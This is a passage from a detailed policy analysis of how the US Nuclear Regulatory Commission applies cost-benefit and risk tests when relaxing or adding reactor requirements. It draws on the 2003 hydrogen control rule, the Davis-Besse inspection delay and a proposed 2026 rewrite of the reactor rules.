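- such an accident would, on average, give the surrounding population a total dose of 1 million person-rem;
- the plant will run for another 30 years.

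The expected dose avoided is 0.00002 × 1,000,000 × 30 = 600 person-rem. At $5,200 each, that is worth $3.12 million.

If the generator costs $1.8 million over its life, it passes. At the 1995 price, the same 600 person-rem would have been worth $1.2 million, and the generator would have failed. The discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits, can also change the result. The benefit of $104,000 a year for 30 years is worth about $2.04 million today at a rate of 3 percent, so the generator passes, but only $1.29 million at 7 percent, so it fails. A full analysis would also count avoided property damage, which would strengthen the case for the generator, and might estimate a dose from the accident much higher or lower than 1 million person-rem.

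None of these choices is improper, but an analyst could reverse the result by reasonably changing any of several assumptions. Licensees can challenge each of those assumptions because the staff bear the burden of proof.

### What a relaxation must show

To relax a requirement under the 2004 guidelines, the staff must document that the public would remain adequately protected and that the cost savings would be "substantial enough to justify taking the action". The NRC's 2018 draft revision, *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, keeps both conditions but requires "sufficient" savings. Under both versions, the staff may cite risk analyses that support the relaxation, together with the agency's original reasons for the requirement.

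Neither the backfit rule nor the numerical screen applies to a relaxation that licensees are free to decline. Under the 2018 draft, the backfit rule does apply if the NRC makes a relaxation mandatory, so the agency would need to show a substantial safety gain before forcing a plant to accept a looser requirement.

Riccio's claim that a cut has to meet no standard is therefore false. In the same exchange in 2000, he said that deregulation could happen "without any safety analysis", then corrected himself to "cost/benefit analysis". Even the corrected version goes too far, because the staff must analyze the savings. But his complaint of unequal treatment is still valid. The NRC must show a substantial gain in safety to add a requirement, whereas to relax one it must show that the savings are worthwhile and that safety stays above the minimum. The guidelines do not tell the staff to price the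 added risk in dollars per person-rem and compare it with the savings, as they would for a third generator.

The NRC screens proposed additions using its safety goals, which it describes as a lower level of risk than the level associated with adequate protection, the minimum. A plant between these two levels is safe enough that the NRC will seldom add requirements, and its existing requirements can still be relaxed. The 1998 guide's limits on risk increases considerably narrow the room for relaxation when individual plants request it, but those limits are guidance, while the backfit rule is binding regulation.

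In June 2000, the commissioners asked whether savings from relaxing one requirement could help pay for adding another. In answer, the NRC (2003) warned that in a voluntary alternative to an existing rule, the net benefit of a relaxation could support a second requirement whose own benefits did not cover its cost. The NRC (2004) then issued criteria for examining requirements individually, so that "bundling" would not hide one that was not worth its cost. The criteria are good accounting if each requirement really is separate, but they also ruled out the easiest way to make a package of risk-informed changes balance, which was to let a plant's savings on useless equipment pay for protection it lacked.

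### Why the program became voluntary

In the passage that Lochbaum quoted in 2000, NRC staff doubted that risk-informed changes would pass the backfit test. The passage came from SECY-98-300, *Options for Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (Travers, 1998), a paper to the commissioners from Travers, then the agency's top career official. The paper set out the choice between imposing the new rules on every plant and making them optional.

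Mandatory rules were attractive because every plant would follow the same requirements and get the same safety benefits. The plants' own risk studies had identified more than 500 safety enhancements, and the NRC could have overseen the important ones under the new rules instead of following them up case by case.

But to impose the rules, the agency would have had to show either that they would substantially increase protection or that they were needed to keep protection adequate. Showing the second would have meant arguing that the existing regulations no longer gave reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had been blunter than the staff nine days earlier. Their *Proposed Commission Paper Concerning Options for Risk-Informed Revisions* (1998) advised that there was "really no choice" but a voluntary program, because a backfit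 analysis would be "virtually impossible to do".

Travers saw obstacles to mandatory changes besides the backfit rule. He expected much of the industry to fight such changes and try to limit them. Plants without their own risk analysts would have had to hire them, and older plants would have had few years left to recover the expense. He also worried that sweeping mandatory changes would suggest that existing plants were not safe enough. He thought licensees would eventually adopt the new rules anyway if they were better.

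After accepting that the program would be voluntary, the staff tried to stop licensees from adopting only the parts they liked. Travers gave the example of a plant's emergency power supply. A licensee might cut quality checks and testing for components ranked as unimportant in the risk study, while giving no extra attention to a gas turbine generator that was ranked as important but that the old rules had not covered. He called this "cherry picking" and wrote that it was "not compatible with the intent of risk-informed regulation". The staff recommended requiring any plant that chose the new rules to accept all of them.

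*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) records that the Commission approved voluntary use but rejected the ban on selective use. The commissioners thought it was too early to decide the question and wanted to settle it when actual rules came up for comment. They also thought a ban would make it harder to recruit plants for trials, which was probably true, given how few were volunteering a year later. But they had a written warning that selective use would reduce burdens without bringing the matching improvements, and they chose to leave that possibility open.

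SECY-98-300 contains another, less noticed difference between adding and removing requirements. NRC regulations let the agency exempt a plant from a rule if there is a "material circumstance" that it did not consider when adopting the rule. Travers thought that a quantitative risk estimate could count as such a circumstance and might justify even an exemption that increased risk. If a new estimate showed instead that a rule was too weak, the staff would still have to pass the backfit test unless they believed that adequate protection was in doubt. Travers acknowledged that this test "sets a high threshold" for raising severe-accident issues with licensees who had not asked for a risk-informed change.

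### Additions that passed and one that failed

In June 2000 Thadani described the station blackout and shutdown-failure rules as safety enhancements "based on costs and benefits". The shutdown-failure rule dates from 1984, before the modern backfit rule, so of the two, only the blackout rule is evidence that a major requirement could pass the modern backfit test.

The NRC issued the blackout rule in June 1988, the same month as the revised backfit rule. It expected the rule to lower core damage frequency by an average of about 26 in a million per reactor-year, well above the later screening threshold of 10 in a million. The agency estimated that the rule would cost about $60 million in total and avoid about 145,000 person-rem of dose. That is roughly $400 per person-rem, well below even the older dollar value the NRC placed on avoided dose.

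Filtered vents were harder to justify. During the 2011 Fukushima accident, operators needed to release gas from the reactor containments to keep rising pressure from breaking them. In November 2012, NRC staff recommended filtered vents for the 31 US reactors with containments of the same or a closely related type. They estimated the cost at about $15 million per reactor, compared with about $2 million for an unfiltered vent that could work in a severe accident.

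The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost of the filters. They relied instead on defense in depth and other qualitative considerations. In March 2013 the Commission ordered the cheaper vents and told the staff to study a possible rule on filtering. It stopped work on that rule in August 2015, after further analysis estimated that the risk of fatal cancer was far below the safety goal even without filters.

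A rough calculation shows how high the hurdle was. If such a reactor has a core damage frequency of 20 in a million per year and 30 years left to run, the chance of an accident in that time is about 6 in 10,000. At the price then in use, $2,000 per person-rem, a $15 million filter would have had to prevent an expected 7,500 person-rem to justify its cost, or 12.5 million person-rem per accident. At $5,200, it would need to prevent about 4.8 million per accident. Counting property damage would lower both figures.

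The case also exposed a weakness in the screen. A filter does not prevent core damage, and the 2004 guidelines state that measures dealing only with the containment "cannot be addressed" by the screening criteria, so the staff had to assess them case by case. A filter mainly protects the surrounding land. According to the 2018 draft guidelines, the Commission found in the same month as the vent decision that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection. The analysis could therefore count contaminated land as a cost, but the risk of contamination could not by itself bring the filters under the exception for adequate protection.

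These estimates fit Uhle's defense of the outcome. But the Commission refused to let defense in depth make up for an unfavorable number, even though the agency routinely cites defense in depth as a reason that a favorable number is not enough to relax a requirement.

After Fukushima, the NRC imposed several other measures without a cost test. In March 2012 it ordered plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power, on the ground that adequate protection required them. The adequate-protection exception was already available, but the Commission was willing to use it only after a disaster.

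### The 2026 rewrite of the reactor rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "review and wholesale revision" of its regulations. In July 2026 the agency proposed much of that revision in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Many of the changes concern reactors not yet built, but some would affect plants now running.

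The table sorts the main provisions by the kind of support the NRC gives for them in its executive summary. Several provisions have more than one kind and appear under the most important one.

| Main support | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Risk estimates, which licensees or applicants would usually supply | Using risk results to justify plant changes without NRC approval; alternatives to prescriptive safety criteria; quality assurance graded by risk; more flexible emergency planning; siting in more populated areas |
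| Operating experience and safety data | Longer renewed licenses, which the order also called for |
| Cost and efficiency | A narrower definition of construction; early site permits with no expiry date; 40-year manufacturing licenses; smaller decommissioning funds for some new designs |
| The order itself | Higher thresholds for NRC-demanded design changes once construction has begun; fixed thresholds for the events that a safety assessment must cover |

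Most provisions in the top row would let a company calculate later, for its own plant or design, whether a particular requirement is unnecessary. The NRC has not made that calculation itself. Such a change uses a risk-informed method, but there is no estimate yet of its effect on public risk. There is also little support from operating experience. The order told the NRC to extend renewed licenses "as appropriate based on available technological and safety data", but the agency's summary mainly cites flexibility and efficiency.

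The proposed change most relevant to the old dispute is to 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on plant changes made without prior approval, which Riccio had criticized in 2000. Licensees could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase in the frequency of an accident, or in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, was not "more than minimal". A separate provision would let them change some of their safety analysis methods without NRC review if they adopted an approved program for checking their models. Licensees could then have more control over both the estimate and the method behind it, and the NRC would have fewer chances to catch a mistake before a change took effect.

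The provisions on design changes widen the gap between the tests for adding and for removing requirements. The order called for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC could demand changes to a reactor under construction. For reactors that use a certified design or a manufacturing license, the NRC proposed thresholds for changes that it initiates, during both construction and operation, and more flexibility for changes that the licensee initiates. The argument for this is that a late design change can be ruinously expensive and a company needs to know that an approved design will stay approved. But the provisions make changes harder for the NRC and easier for the licensee, regardless of the estimated risk.

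The package would add requirements as well as relax them. The NRC wants to allow fuel with more than 5 percent uranium-235, the current practical ceiling, and would pair this with new requirements on how fuel breaks up and disperses in an accident. The staff had wanted this kind of exchange in 1998.

The NRC defends the changes as the product of decades of experience, feedback from nuclear experts and earlier modernization efforts, and says its own technical experts vetted them. It also cites the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law, as a reason to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security. The agency acknowledges that some of the changes "had not been advanced as regulatory priorities" until the order prompted it to speed up. This fits the industry's view that good ideas had sat unused for years. It also means that the White House set the timing, rather than a new finding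 about safety.

When the order came out, Lyman, speaking for UCS, warned that it would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. The proposal gives some support to the first concern, since several provisions exist because the order required them. Nobody can test the second yet. A narrower criticism is that the NRC has published a figure for the savings without a matching one for risk. It expects the package to save itself and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or $802 million at a discount rate of 7 percent. At $5,200 per person-rem, $1.86 billion is equivalent to about 360,000 person-rem. The equal treatment Riccio asked for would require the NRC to show that the package adds less expected dose than that, and the executive summary contains no estimate of added dose.

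In July 2026 the package was still a proposal, with 45 days for public comment. The order had given the NRC 18 months, until November 2026, to finish its final rules, which left only a few months to consider the comments. Part 53, the separate rules for new reactors, was already in force, and the proposal would amend it. The NRC did not list the backfit rule among the major provisions to be revised. That rule, last amended in July 2024, still required a substantial increase in protection in the eCFR edition of 17 July 2026.

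## The hydrogen control rule of 2003

The NRC's review of its hydrogen rule, 10 CFR 50.44, is the closest thing to a controlled test of how the agency treats relaxations and additions, because the same team found grounds for both and reported to the same commissioners. In 2000 the staff used risk estimates to conclude that some of the required equipment did almost nothing for safety and that 13 reactors lacked protection they probably needed. The NRC granted the relaxation in 2003. It never wrote the new igniter requirement for the 13 reactors, although their owners eventually promised to provide the protection voluntarily.

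### How hydrogen threatens the containment

The cladding around reactor fuel is a zirconium alloy. If the fuel loses its cooling water and overheats, the cladding takes oxygen from the steam, which releases hydrogen and heat. The heat can make the fuel even hotter. If molten fuel then breaks out of the reactor vessel, it reacts with the concrete below and produces more combustible gas. NRC staff warned that the gas could burn fast enough to breach the containment building.

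When the NRC adopted the rule in 1978, it required plants to prepare for the hydrogen released if up to 5 percent of the cladding reacted. In the Three Mile Island accident the next year, about 45 percent reacted. According to the NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003), the agency added requirements in 1981 and 1985 for the containment designs most vulnerable to burning hydrogen. By 2000, the main protection at each type of plant was as follows.

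| Containment design | Reactors | Main protection against burning hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Large dry or sub-atmospheric | 60 | A big, strong building, in which small random burns use up the gas |
| Mark I and Mark II | 30 | Nitrogen in the building, which leaves too little oxygen for a fire |
| Ice condenser | 9 | Igniters |
| Mark III | 4 | Igniters |

Igniters set off small burns before enough hydrogen collects for a large one. NRC's *Issue 189* describes them as essentially diesel engine glow plugs. Plants also had recombiners, which combine hydrogen with oxygen to make water but can handle only modest amounts, and monitors, which measure the hydrogen in the building.

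The ice condenser and Mark III designs depend on igniters because their buildings are small and weak. Their designers expected ice or a pool of water to condense the steam from a burst pipe, so they did not make the buildings strong enough to hold high pressure. Ice and water do not condense hydrogen. The igniters run on AC power, so they stop working in a station blackout.

### One review, two conclusions

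The pressure to change the rule came from people who wanted relief from its requirements. In September 1999 the NRC exempted the San Onofre plant from hydrogen requirements as part of a pilot program with the Nuclear Energy Institute. The next month Bob Christie of Performance Technology asked the agency to drop the requirements for recombiners and monitors at all plants but keep those for nitrogen and igniters. In 2000, when the institute sent the NRC its list of rules to revise, the agency's outside advisers observed that the list seemed "primarily driven by burden reduction". They still thought it useful because companies know best what a rule costs them, according to a letter published by the NRC.

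Mary Drouin, who led the staff's work, told the advisers in March 2000 that the review could add requirements as well as delete them, according to the transcript in NRC's *470th Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2000). At the June 2000 briefing, she told the commissioners that the staff were considering dropping the requirements for recombiners and for strict safety classification of the monitors. They were also considering requiring igniters in the two weaker designs to work during a station blackout, a danger that she said was "not currently covered by the regulation".

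According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, Merrifield cited the igniters as a reason not to dismiss the program yet, and even Riccio said he was encouraged to hear the staff admit to problems.

### Why the recombiners could go

Recombiners were sized for the hydrogen from a 5 percent reaction, which was too little to break a containment early. A severe accident would produce far more than they could handle. In the first 24 hours they would be useless at every type of plant, because there would be either too much hydrogen or too little oxygen. They might help days later, when radiation had split enough water to form a new explosive mixture. But the staff reasoned that by then operators would have had time to vent the building under their severe accident guidelines, which the industry had adopted voluntarily in the 1990s.

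The NRC kept the requirement for hydrogen monitors because emergency crews use them to judge how badly the fuel has melted and whether to vent. But it let plants use ordinary commercial instruments, without the earthquake testing and duplication that the old classification required.

NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* estimates the net benefit of each change over 35 years, in 2002 dollars at a 7 percent discount rate.

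| Change | Reactors | Net benefit per reactor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop recombiners at pressurized-water and Mark III plants | 73 | $450,000 | $32.9 million |
| Drop recombiners at Mark I and II plants | 30 | $438,000 | $13.1 million |
| Allow commercial-grade monitors | 103 | $517,000 | $53 million |

Almost all of this $99 million came from lower costs. The staff could not quantify how cheaper monitors would affect public risk, so they entered the effect as approximately zero. That was a reasonable guess, because the igniters and the nitrogen don't need a monitor to activate them. But it favored the change, and the Commission later did not allow a similar guess in favor of filtered vents.

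French regulators responded to the weakness of the old recombiners by requiring a newer kind that works without electricity. In June 2001 they ordered the national utility to install the new devices at all its pressurized-water reactors by the end of 2007. Each plant would need about 40 of them to cope with a severe accident. According to an NRC paper, the commissioners asked their staff that December to explain why such devices would fail a cost-benefit test. The staff had concluded that large American containments did not need them, and attributed the disagreement with the French to different assumptions about how much hydrogen would form and how it would ignite. The case for dropping the old recombiners was strong, but the judgment that nothing should replace them was open to dispute.

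### Why the igniters needed backup power

Backup power for igniters would reduce the chance that damaged fuel led to a large release, but not the chance of fuel damage itself. For the ice condenser reactors, the NRC staff began with an average blackout accident frequency of 6.7 in a million per reactor-year. A recent study had found that uncontrolled hydrogen would break this type of containment in about 90 percent of such accidents. Multiplying the two gives about 6.1 in a million, and blackouts caused by fires and earthquakes bring the total to about 7.1 in a million. For the Mark III reactors, the staff counted only blackouts in which power did not return in time, and got about 3 in a million.

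These numbers are large by the NRC's own standards. If the plants had already had backup power for their igniters and had asked to remove it, the change would have raised their large early release frequency by 3 to 7 in a million, well above the 1998 guide's usual limit of 1 in a million.

The staff acknowledged that the estimates were rough. They had borrowed fire and earthquake figures from plants of other designs, and for the ice condensers they did not account for the chance that power would return before the hydrogen ignited. Even so, internal blackouts alone put the ice condensers well above the agency's screening threshold of 1 in a million. The Mark III reactors would have been just below the threshold without fires and earthquakes.

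The case looked less clear when measured by radiation dose. For Sequoyah, an ice condenser plant in Tennessee with relatively few people living nearby, the staff's computer model gave an average of 6.4 person-rem per reactor-year, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 20. Adjusting the average to a standard population density raised it to 13.7, or 124 a year for all nine reactors, above the NRC's screening threshold of 100. Without the adjustment, the total would have been about 58.

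Avoiding 13.7 person-rem a year is worth about $360,000 per reactor, at the $2,000 per person-rem then in use and with the discount rate and plant life that the staff used for recombiners. An outside contractor, Energy Research, Inc., estimated only 3 person-rem a year for a different ice condenser plant, worth about $78,000. The staff's adjusted figure for a Mark III reactor, 3.1 person-rem a year, is worth about $82,000. Avoided property damage would increase all three values. The equipment could be simple, since batteries or a portable generator could run the igniters. The contractor concluded that the fix for the ice condensers was worth its cost.

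But it was probably not a complete fix. *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Potential Improvements for Ice Condenser Containments* reports calculations in which backup power for both the igniters and the air circulation fans greatly reduced the threat of detonation but did not eliminate it. Extra igniters among the ice might have helped more.

### Whether savings should pay for protection

Counting the savings on recombiners and monitors toward the cost of backup power for igniters could change whether that power passed a cost-benefit test. An ice condenser plant stood to gain about $967,000 from the two relaxations. If backup power cost $500,000, a hypothetical figure, it would fail on its own because its benefit was $360,000, but it would pass by about $827,000 if the savings were counted.

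The same arithmetic shows the danger of bundling. At a Mark III plant, the $500,000 supply would bring only $82,000 in benefits, yet the package would still pass by $549,000. An agency that counted the savings could justify almost any addition by pairing it with a large enough relaxation. Merrifield's worry at the briefing was justified on economic grounds, because a plant can save the money on recombiners whether or not it buys anything for its igniters. The argument for a package is that it let the NRC get an addition that companies had little reason to request.

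In late 2000, when the commissioners still expected the new version of the rule to be optional, they voted on whether plants could adopt only the parts they liked. Four of the five opposed this, and Dicus wanted to wait for an actual proposal. In NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2001), Meserve warned that plants could choose "only those changes that reduce burden, while ignoring those that improve safety". He also wanted the staff to put any substantial safety improvement through the backfit process, so that it could apply to every affected plant.

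McGaffigan thought that an optional rule could both remove and add requirements without a formal backfit analysis, and called this central to the "two-edged sword" of risk-informed regulation. He still wanted a cost-benefit case for each addition, because plants would never adopt a rule full of requirements that were not worth their cost. Commissioner Nils Diaz was more suspicious of the word "voluntary". He pointed out that a plant that chose to adopt an optional rule had to obey all of it, so the agency could build up a second rulebook with little or no backfit analysis.

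On 19 January 2001 the Commission adopted a compromise, recorded by Vietti-Cook. Plants could not pick individual elements of the optional rule, a ban on selective use that the Commission had declined to adopt in 1999. The rule needed no backfit analysis, but any new requirement had to be "justifiable on some cost-benefit basis".

The ban never took effect for hydrogen, because the staff split the package seven months later. They had realized that no plant needed recombiners, so deleting the requirement was simpler than offering an optional rule under which every plant would reach the same conclusion. They moved the igniter question to the NRC's program for unresolved safety problems, where it became Generic Safety Issue 189. The commissioners approved the new plan on 31 December 2001.

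The staff had also described a slower option: leaving the rule unchanged for the 13 igniter-dependent reactors until the staff settled Issue 189. They preferred the faster option because they considered it more complete and efficient. Waiting would have delayed only about an eighth of the industry's savings and given the owners of those reactors a reason to want the igniter question settled quickly.

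### What happened to each half

| Date | Recombiners and monitors | Backup power for igniters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | Staff recommend relaxation | Staff recommend further study of added protection |
| August 2001 | Staff propose deleting the recombiner requirement for all plants | Staff move the question to Issue 189 |
| August 2002 | NRC publishes a proposed rule | Technical assessment continues |
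| December 2002 | | NRC research office concludes that both designs need backup power |
| September 2003 | NRC publishes the final rule, effective 16 October | Staff are working toward a rule |
| November 2003 | | Outside advisers recommend a rule |
| November 2004 | | Staff decide to seek voluntary action instead |
| June 2007 | | NRC accepts written commitments from the owners |

The igniter proposal grew weaker at each stage. In January 2003 the staff responsible for operating reactors planned to issue an order, but senior managers chose to write a rule, which was slower. The outside advisers had suggested in a 2002 letter, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that plants deal with the problem through their own accident guidelines, and had asked for guidance on how to treat uncertainty in cost-benefit decisions. By November 2003 the advisers wanted a rule requiring a small generator,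 already in place and wired up, or something equivalent. A year later the staff turned to voluntary proposals from the industry.

In June 2005 the staff reported their full cost-benefit analysis to the Commission. They found that backup power might substantially improve safety at ice condenser plants at a justifiable cost, and that the voluntary proposals would provide most of that benefit. For Mark III plants, the costs of every option exceeded its benefits. The staff added that they had not fully evaluated fires, earthquakes and security threats, and that the improvement in defense in depth was a further, unquantified benefit.

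Security reviews of the plants then delayed the commitments until 15 June 2007. On that date the NRC accepted them from the owners of both designs and promised inspections. Many plants had already finished the physical work by early 2006. A later NRC status report gave September 2010 as the target for closing the issue, ten years after the staff's recommendation.

The portable generators that the NRC ordered after Fukushima probably gave the 13 reactors another source of igniter power, this time as a legal requirement. The agency also carried out a "detailed holistic review" of hydrogen control at power reactors (NRC 2020).

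### Results on the four tests

The 2003 rule left existing plants with fewer requirements. The NRC dropped the requirements for recombiners and their backup purge systems, loosened the standards for monitors, and added no requirements for igniter power. But it still required nitrogen and igniters, which provided nearly all the protection, so plants lost much less safety than the number of deleted requirements would suggest.

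Estimated public risk fell overall, because the relaxations changed it very little and the backup power reduced it. The harm came from the delay in adding that power. If all 13 reactors had run without it from June 2000 to June 2007, the chance of a large release that working igniters would have prevented would have been about 1 in 1,900, based on the staff's figures. The real chance was lower, because many plants finished the work early and the estimates were probably too high.

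The relaxation clearly had to meet a lower standard. The staff could treat an unmeasured effect on safety as zero when they loosened the monitor requirements, but unmeasured benefits did not lead to a rule on igniters. The backfit rule was only one of the causes. Security reviews accounted for some of the delay, and the staff's analysis favored an addition at only nine of the 13 reactors.

The NRC acted on the finding that called for more protection, pursuing the problem for years and getting a response from every affected owner. Lyman's complaint that the agency settled for voluntary measures is correct, but the industry can reasonably reply that the protection eventually came without a rule. Voluntary measures even covered the four Mark III reactors, where the agency's own analysis would not have supported a requirement. The owners' commitments also had some legal force through the backfit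 rule's compliance exception.

That reply is more convincing about the equipment than about the process. The owners had received their relief by right in October 2003, regardless of what they did about the igniters. For the next four years, the NRC had to negotiate with them for the matching protection when they had nothing more to gain from the rule.

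## The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse in 2001

In November 2001, the NRC used the 1998 guide to decide whether the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which probably had cracks, could put off an inspection. It let the plant run for seven more weeks. When the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel. The NRC's own risk estimate, judged against the guide's limits, supported shutting the plant, so the case is less clearly a failure of risk-informed regulation than it looks.

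### From cracked nozzles to the cavity

The lid of a pressurized-water reactor, called the vessel head, has dozens of metal tubes, or nozzles, running through it. The nozzles house the mechanisms that move the control rods. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets coolant leak, while a crack around its circumference can break the nozzle off and leave a hole through which coolant escapes.

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks running around several nozzles. According to GAO's 2004 report on Davis-Besse, the NRC and the industry then identified 12 reactors that either had cracks already or closely resembled Oconee in operating time and temperature. In August the NRC asked their owners to plan to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why a later date would be safe. All but two owners planned to meet the date. The NRC agreed to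 let one wait until mid-January. The other, Davis-Besse's licensee FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the plant's refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

The NRC had good reason to expect leaks. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that leaks were likely. Davis-Besse's license allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds in the coolant. The staff drafted an order to shut the plant down and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. The NRC had issued such an order to an operating plant only once before, in 1987, after it discovered control room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

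At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to prevent it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. Brian Sheron, the manager who led the decision, asked his staff whether they could accept the new date, and three of them objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant unsafe to run until then. Nobody did, according to the consultants whose review GAO published with its report, and the agency dropped the order.

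In March 2002 workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor vessel head and found three cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple. The coolant contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, and leaking acid had corroded the steel down to a stainless steel lining about 0.2 inches thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

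### Two estimates of the same danger

FirstEnergy and the NRC each estimated how much the nozzle cracks added to the plant's core damage frequency. Both multiplied the frequency of a nozzle breaking off by the chance that the fuel would then be damaged despite emergency cooling.

| | FirstEnergy | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle breaks off, per year | 2.6 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 |
| Core damage follows | 2.7 in 1,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
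| Added core damage frequency, per year | 7 in a million | 54 in a million |
| Added chance of core damage over seven weeks | 0.9 in a million | 7 in a million, rounded to 5 in a million |

FirstEnergy started from 16 leaking nozzles at five similar reactors over 15 reactor-years, or about 1.1 leaks a year. It then estimated how many leaks its past inspections would have missed and how fast the cracks would grow. The NRC used the same growth rates but gave the inspections much less credit, because the company's records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections were so poor. The NRC's calculation gave a frequency of 34 in 1,000 a year for a broken nozzle. An NRC analyst then lowered it to 20 in 1,000, reasoning that the calculation should reflect a best estimate instead of a cautious one. Without that adjustment, the added core damage frequency would have been 92 in a million.

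GAO's consultants, three university nuclear engineers, had trouble finding out where the estimate of 20 in 1,000 came from. Different officials they interviewed credited it to Argonne National Laboratory, FirstEnergy or the company's contractor. Argonne had done a detailed analysis, but its numbers did not match the estimate, and the NRC had apparently set the work aside as unfinished. Nobody at the agency had calculated how uncertain the estimate was. The consultants thought the likely error was so large that the estimate was of questionable value.

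FirstEnergy's calculation left out four nozzles at the center of the head, which a contractor had judged not susceptible to the cracks that could break them off. Three of the four had cracks right through the metal, and one of those three also had a crack running around it.

The worst omission was corrosion, which neither calculation included. NRC staff assumed that leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave a dry, harmless powder. But a 1987 industry study had found that concentrated boric acid could corrode steel by up to four inches a year. The NRC had noted in 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, although it expected the damage to take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. Asked about corrosion tests published in 1998, an NRC official said that the industry's research institute had not formally submitted them. The institute had not done so because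 the NRC charges a fee for submissions.

### Above the limit or within it

Under the 1998 guide, the NRC does not normally consider a change that adds more than 10 in a million a year to core damage frequency. FirstEnergy's estimate of the increase was below that limit, but the NRC's was more than five times the limit. The plant's existing core damage frequency was between 40 and 66 in a million a year, so by the NRC's estimate the cracks roughly doubled the risk.

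In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) called this comparison wrong because the yearly figure of 54 in a million was only "an intermediate step". The plant was going to run for only seven weeks, so the staff had multiplied the yearly figure by that fraction of a year and obtained about 5 in a million, which was within the guide's limits.

GAO's consultants compared this averaging to a driver who goes 100 miles an hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage otherwise, and claims an average speed of 10. They found no basis for it in the guide. GAO also found no evidence that anyone at the NRC had done the calculation that way before February 2004.

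The NRC's argument has more merit than the consultants allowed, because a limit written for permanent changes is poorly suited to a temporary danger. The guide lets the agency consider a permanent change that raises risk by 9 in a million a year, which would total 270 in a million over 30 years. The delay added about 7 in a million once.

But the NRC then needed another limit. One official cited its guidance on relaxing license conditions for equipment, which accepts an added chance of about 0.5 in a million, a tenth of the figure for Davis-Besse. The NRC later said this limit was irrelevant because it was meant for very high risks lasting a few hours. Under the industry's own guidelines, a risk as large as Davis-Besse's called for further steps to evaluate or manage it. Because the NRC did not record in 2001 which limit it was applying, it cannot show that any limit constrained the decision.

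### The other four principles

Keeping any increase in risk small is only one of the guide's five principles. The table compares the staff's views before the decision with the NRC's defense in a December 2002 evaluation and in its letter to GAO.

| Principle | Staff view in autumn 2001 | NRC's later defense |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | Met in September, probably not met by late November | Met, because past inspections followed the industry code |
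| Defense in depth | Not met | Met, because all three barriers were intact and reliable |
| Safety margins | Not met | Met, because even the largest cracks found at other plants left the nozzles well short of breaking |
| Small increase in risk | Not met | Met, at about 5 in a million |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not relevant to so short a period |

The staff's doubts came largely from the inspection rules, which did not require removing the insulation above the head, so an inspector could comply without seeing every nozzle. FirstEnergy's offer did not address this, and GAO found no record of an analysis showing how the offer helped the plant meet the principles. One NRC official dismissed the company's measures as "window dressing", since a slightly cooler reactor would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks. The staff did value FirstEnergy's promise to assign an operator to start emergency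 cooling, but they learned after the decision that the company planned to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

The NRC's claim about the barriers is the hardest to accept, because the pressure boundary is one of the three barriers and FirstEnergy had told the NRC's outside advisers that it estimated about nine nozzles were leaking.

### The owner's costs and the burden of proof

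The NRC's internal investigator, the Inspector General, reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The commissioners rejected this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003) replied on their behalf that the staff had first agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern over the extra weeks. He accepted part of one finding, that the staff had documented the decision too late and had not fully understood the company's measures, and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He also noted that the Inspector General had not challenged the staff's technical assessment.

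GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the charge about costs. FirstEnergy certainly asked for the delay for financial reasons, and several NRC staff members told GAO's consultants of pressure from the industry, Congress and the commissioners to keep plants running. But nobody compared the cost of an early shutdown with the risk of waiting. The NRC probably could not lawfully have considered cost anyway. The 1987 court ruling excluded it from decisions about adequate protection, and the Inspector General reported that the NRC's director of reactor regulation had said that adequate protection could not be assured at Davis-Besse without the inspections.

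The Inspector General also found that the NRC had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Meserve denied this, pointing out that the draft order rested on a potential hazard, which did not require such proof. He acknowledged, though, that the staff could not have based an order on the license's ban on leakage without establishing that there was a leak. Confirming a leak required shutting down the plant to inspect it.

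So a probable leak was not enough to enforce a fixed rule, yet a rough estimate with no error range helped justify continued operation. Consistent use of probability would have counted the likely leaks against the plant too. NIRS, a watchdog group, objected that the staff had overturned an earlier judgment they had reached after considerably more deliberation.

### The estimates made after the damage

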